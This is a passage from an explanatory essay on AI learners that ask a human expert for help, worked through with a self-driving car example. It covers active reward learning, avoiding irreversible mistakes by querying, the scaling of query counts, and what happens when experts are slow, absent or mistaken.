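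|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The car chooses the second track, although the first offers more information in total. In this method, information measures how strongly the expert's best behaviour depends on a preference. The learner therefore asks no questions about a preference that would not affect any plan in the available environments.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after $n$ rounds of demonstrations, the reward lost in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, though the first phase takes longer when there are more. In a completely new environment, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations the alternatives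 needed.

The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily rational with a known noise level. If the expert departs from this model, the guarantee weakens in proportion. A driver who wrongly believes that all short roads are closed would give misleading demonstrations on every test track, however carefully the car chose the tracks.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

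Most learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error, so it can try everything and keep what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails. The learner must choose between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without other information, it can find out which is which only by opening one, and then it is too late to switch, so it needs someone who already knows to tell it.

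Their learner trains a predictor of the expert's actions. Before following a prediction, it looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the expert took the predicted action. If that situation is further than a threshold $\varepsilon$ from the current one, the learner asks and does what the expert says. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving the predictor.

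Suppose visibility is all that matters on a foggy road and $\varepsilon$ is 10 metres. The expert has driven on at 200 metres and stopped at 40. If the predictor predicts "drive on" at 195 metres, the car drives on, because the expert did so at a visibility only 5 metres different. If it predicts "drive on" at 45 metres, the car asks the expert, because the only example within 10 metres is the one at 40, where the expert stopped.

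The method assumes local generalisation, which means that using the expert's action from a situation at distance $d$ increases the chance of disaster by at most $L \times d$. Each wrong prediction that the learner follows therefore adds at most $L\varepsilon$. If $L$ is 0.1 percentage points per metre and $\varepsilon$ is 10 metres, five wrong predictions add at most 5 percentage points in total. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one metre lowers this limit to 0.5 percentage points, but the learner then needs about ten times as many examples to cover the same range of visibility, or about 100 times as many if two measurements matter instead of one.

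*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) introduced this model solely for avoiding disaster. The 2025 paper proves that a learner with this protection also earns nearly as much reward as the expert. The learner can lose reward by taking worse actions than the expert or by reaching worse situations. The protection limits both losses because it covers every kind of harm that satisfies the assumption. The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help both tend to zero, even if the learner never sees the same situation twice.

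They do so very slowly when situations are complex. With $n$ measurements and $T$ steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constant factors, a learner with a million steps would ask the expert on about 3% of them if one measurement mattered, 53% if ten did and 93% if a hundred did. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their learner starts with no recorded data, and they suggest that starting with some could greatly reduce the number of questions.

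The learner also needs a reliable measure of similarity. Two camera images that differ only in the colour of a traffic light are almost identical pixel by pixel, but they require opposite actions. Plaut and colleagues compare this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

### Slow, absent and mistaken experts

Waiting for an answer reduces its value. When the short road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, the driver's answer saves four minutes on average. If the car has to stand still for six minutes until she replies, it should take the long road without asking. If the roads divide ten minutes ahead, it can ask now and keep driving while it waits, so it loses no time. A car that is about to hit something can't wait for a reply, so the designer has to choose in advance what it does when no answer arrives.

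Cohen and colleagues' imitator has no rule for what to do when the expert doesn't answer. Suppose one of its two models always chooses A, and the other chooses A once in a thousand times and B otherwise. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model assigns it, which is 0.001 for A and zero for B, and asks the expert the other 99.9% of the time. If nobody replies and it rescales these probabilities to add up to one, it will always choose A, even though one model assigns A a probability of only 0.001. Stopping instead may be safer for a car on a quiet street, but not for one on a railway crossing.

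Waiting can also cause trouble when many learners do it together, and a commenter on the forum post asked whether cautious systems might all stop at the same time. The first snowfall, for example, could stop cars across a city and send thousands of questions at once to the drivers who could answer them. Plaut and colleagues leave learning without an expert to future work. They mention that a system could learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning.

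Neither method checks whether the expert's answer is right, so both can guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the expert. Plaut and colleagues describe a stronger 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the learner can eventually do as well as possible if the expert takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

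A learner that knows how often the expert is wrong can use this to decide whether to ask. Suppose the short road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, and the driver's answer is right 80% of the time. If she says it is clear, taking the short road saves an average of $0.8 \times 8 - 0.2 \times 30 = 0.4$ minutes. She says so half the time, so asking saves an average of 0.2 minutes, compared with four if she were always right. If she were right less than 79% of the time, the car would take the long road whatever she said, so there would be no point in asking.

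A second opinion can help more than the first. If two drivers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the car should take the short road only when both say it is clear. Asking both is worth about 2 minutes, ten times as much as asking one.
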